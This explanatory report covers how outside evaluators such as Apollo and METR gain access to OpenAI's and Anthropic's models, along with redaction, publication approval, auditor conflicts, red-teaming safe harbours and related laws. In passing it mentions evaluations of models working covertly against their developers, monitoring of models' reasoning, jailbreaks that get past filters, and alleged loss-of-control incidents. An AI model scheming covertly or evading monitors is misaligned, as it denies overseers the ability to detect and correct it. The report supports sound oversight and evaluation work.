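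OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a *formal attestation*. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Requiring confirmation guards against errors, since an engineer may be wrong about work elsewhere in the company. But it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report if Apollo has no other evidence for it.

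The other three organisations have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. METR also plans to retest OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, using models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire will study models' internal calculations during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

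METR's agreement is also the most generous one Anthropic offers. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Apollo's terms on the right to publish look better than SecureBio's.

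#### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Critics of OpenAI's programme argue that it falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

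OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about what they learn informally.

The critics are right about the promise, because an employee who could speak freely only to approved colleagues would not have ordinary employee access. OpenAI's reply explains why it might begin cautiously, but doesn't show that these terms match what Altman described.

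A developer that chooses whom an evaluator interviews can hide a problem without intending to. Suppose 100 people work on a model and five of them know of a serious fault. An evaluator who interviews 20 people at random has a 68% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If managers propose the 20 who know most about the official tests, that chance could be zero.

How much an evaluator needs free conversations with staff depends on the claim being checked. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitoring the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo can investigate training and test results largely with data and model access. Conversations with staff matter more for internal use, because an engineer may remember an incident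 that is missing from the monitoring records.

Slack messages would be useful for the same reason, though mainly as leads. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff had answered with little thought.

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. Apollo's agreement allows it to disclose those limits, but OpenAI's control over contacts falls short of the private interviews METR proposed.

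### The cost of redaction

An evaluator can have excellent access and still be unable to show the public why it reached its conclusions. This happened with METR's report of 5 November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had begun the work in August, under terms that predated the October agreement. Its account of those terms appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed.

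Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence, marking what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers learned the estimated speed-up and that METR had seen no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress over the next 12 months. But Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project and that it was not confident in its current view.

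Redaction does less damage when the hidden evidence is easy to interpret, because most competent reviewers would draw the same conclusion from it. In this case, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details about what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

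His second reason is stronger because it would apply even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in secrecy. It is a better justification for hiding how the company became faster than for hiding how much faster it became, though some evidence probably reveals both. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic withheld the right evidence without seeing what it removed.

A reviewer who has seen the full text can check whether a developer's redactions are justified. For its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted version and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, but they no longer have only the developer's word that the omissions were harmless. The October agreement goes further by limiting redactions to narrow categories, which, according to CNA, include certain details of model architecture. The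 first reports under those terms will show how much evidence Anthropic places in those categories.

#### Should the evidence be public?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, before the November report appeared. She thinks it is too early to focus on verifying companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are vague and there are no settled methods for testing them. In her view, outsiders should instead form hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do.

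She gives three reasons for publishing that evidence. Companies could learn from one another in enough detail to copy a safety method and see whether it works for them, which is difficult to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they gain much less from rapid progress than the companies' employees do. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

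Publishing the number of attempts, the attackers' skill and the success rate helps readers judge whether a safeguard works. If two evaluators reported only that a filter was "adequate", nobody could tell that one had attacked it for a month and the other for an afternoon.

Full disclosure has drawbacks that Cotra partly acknowledges. She expects some redactions for trade secrets, and her team's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but omitted its prompts. In tests of safeguards, the evidence may also include a jailbreak that still works. An evaluator could reasonably withhold the exact prompt until the developer fixes the weakness but still publish how long the jailbreak took to find and how much harmful help it produced.

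#### Approval before publication

Until recently, evaluators often needed a developer's approval to publish anything based on confidential information. METR noted in its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

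METR had given a similar warning about its early work on GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes those projects as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements and says nobody should regard them as audits.

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the outputs of non-public models as confidential, and define those models to include any version that the public can't use on the proposed date of publication. On that wording, an evaluator would need permission to publish results from a version without safeguards, even after the protected version was released. Measuring a safeguard's effect requires results from both versions, but the evaluator might be free to report only the failure rate with the filter on, not the rate with it off. Findings about a model that OpenAI decided never to release would also remain confidential.

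### Independence by permission

Social media research offers a precedent for careful outside work on a company's terms. Before the 2020 US election, Meta let a group of academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's political attitudes. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over their papers' conclusions, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. In one experiment, the researchers showed some users posts in chronological order instead of their normal feed and found no significant effect on polarisation over three months.

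Michael Wagner, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed Meta's project with outside researchers as its independent rapporteur. He considered the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. Meta held the data and could limit what the researchers studied, and its staff knew far more than the outsiders about what the company could measure. An outside evaluator needs to know which records exist in order to request them.

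In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues reported in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election, which they estimated had reduced the share of misinformation in users' feeds by at least 24%. The academics who tested the time-ordered feed had therefore compared it with a version of Facebook that had unusually little misinformation, and their results may not apply to the version people use at other times. An evaluator testing an AI safeguard needs a complete record of what the developer changed during the trial, which those academics lacked.

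### Who pays, who moves and who might leak

In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to keep refusing payment from the companies it examines. Few evaluators can raise that much. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an evaluator may still worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

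Evidence from another industry suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor can greatly affect the accuracy of an audit. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

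The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much the method of choosing auditors contributed. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model. But the result is a good reason to try a common fund for AI evaluations, with someone other than the developer choosing the evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own.

Personal and business ties create subtler pressures. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had previously worked on safety at OpenAI. Such experience helps evaluators understand what they are examining, but friendships and the prospect of a job may make criticism harder. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that might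 later sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest. Evaluators could at least disclose these ties and agree to a waiting period before taking a job with a company they have examined.

Developers also have reason to worry about leaks. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff may learn secrets that each company would like to keep from the other. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible computers. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

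These worries justify strict security, but not refusing all access. Anthropic gave METR's team company laptops and office space so that they could study sensitive material without copying it to METR's own computers. A company can also let evaluators see material that they may not publish. If it denies access because publication might be harmful, nobody outside the company can tell whether the hidden evidence supports its claims.

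### Testers nobody invited

Some valuable tests come from people who have no agreement with the developer. They can choose their own questions and publish without anyone's approval, but companies' terms of use often forbid what a tester has to do, such as trying to get past a filter. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the risk of losing an account or facing a lawsuit discourages such research.

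Outside evaluators face a real risk of losing access. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising and misinformation on the platform. The company said their tool had collected data without permission, while the researchers said volunteers had installed it to share the advertisements they saw.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they worked in good faith and followed rules for reporting weaknesses. A technical safe harbour would protect them from account suspension. The technical safe harbour is harder to provide, because an honest tester trying to obtain instructions for a weapon looks much like a criminal doing the same thing. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants,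 or that companies could let suspended researchers appeal.

Neither protection would give testers access to the model without its safeguards, so uninvited testers can find failures more easily than they can measure what a safeguard contributes. Because they can test without an invitation, they are still a useful check on evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill.

### What laws and agreements require

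The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has some of the most specific terms on outside evaluation. These terms apply to models that may pose *systemic risks*, such as helping people make weapons or escaping human control. A developer that signs the Code agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none.

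Signatories also agree that, after release, they will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chain of thought of both where available. They agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for publishing their findings, provided the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and reporting weaknesses. This is close to a safe harbour, but the developer still uses its own criteria to decide who qualifies.

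Signing the Code is voluntary, although companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta declined.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks. A company can comply by disclosing that it involved none. Legislators have also considered bills on auditing, with SB 315 in Illinois and SB 813 and AB 1405 in California.

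As introduced in 2025, the two California bills dealt with different problems. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification help developers defend themselves against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. If developers could choose among several bodies, the bodies might compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat seem to have done. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that people be able to report auditors' misconduct. A register would make dishonest auditors easier to identify, but wouldn't by itself give auditors access to models.

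The main federal commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so critics can't ask a court to enforce it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord.

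In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegations have not been proved, but during the case the state can seek internal documents and sworn testimony from employees whom OpenAI has not put on an approved list.
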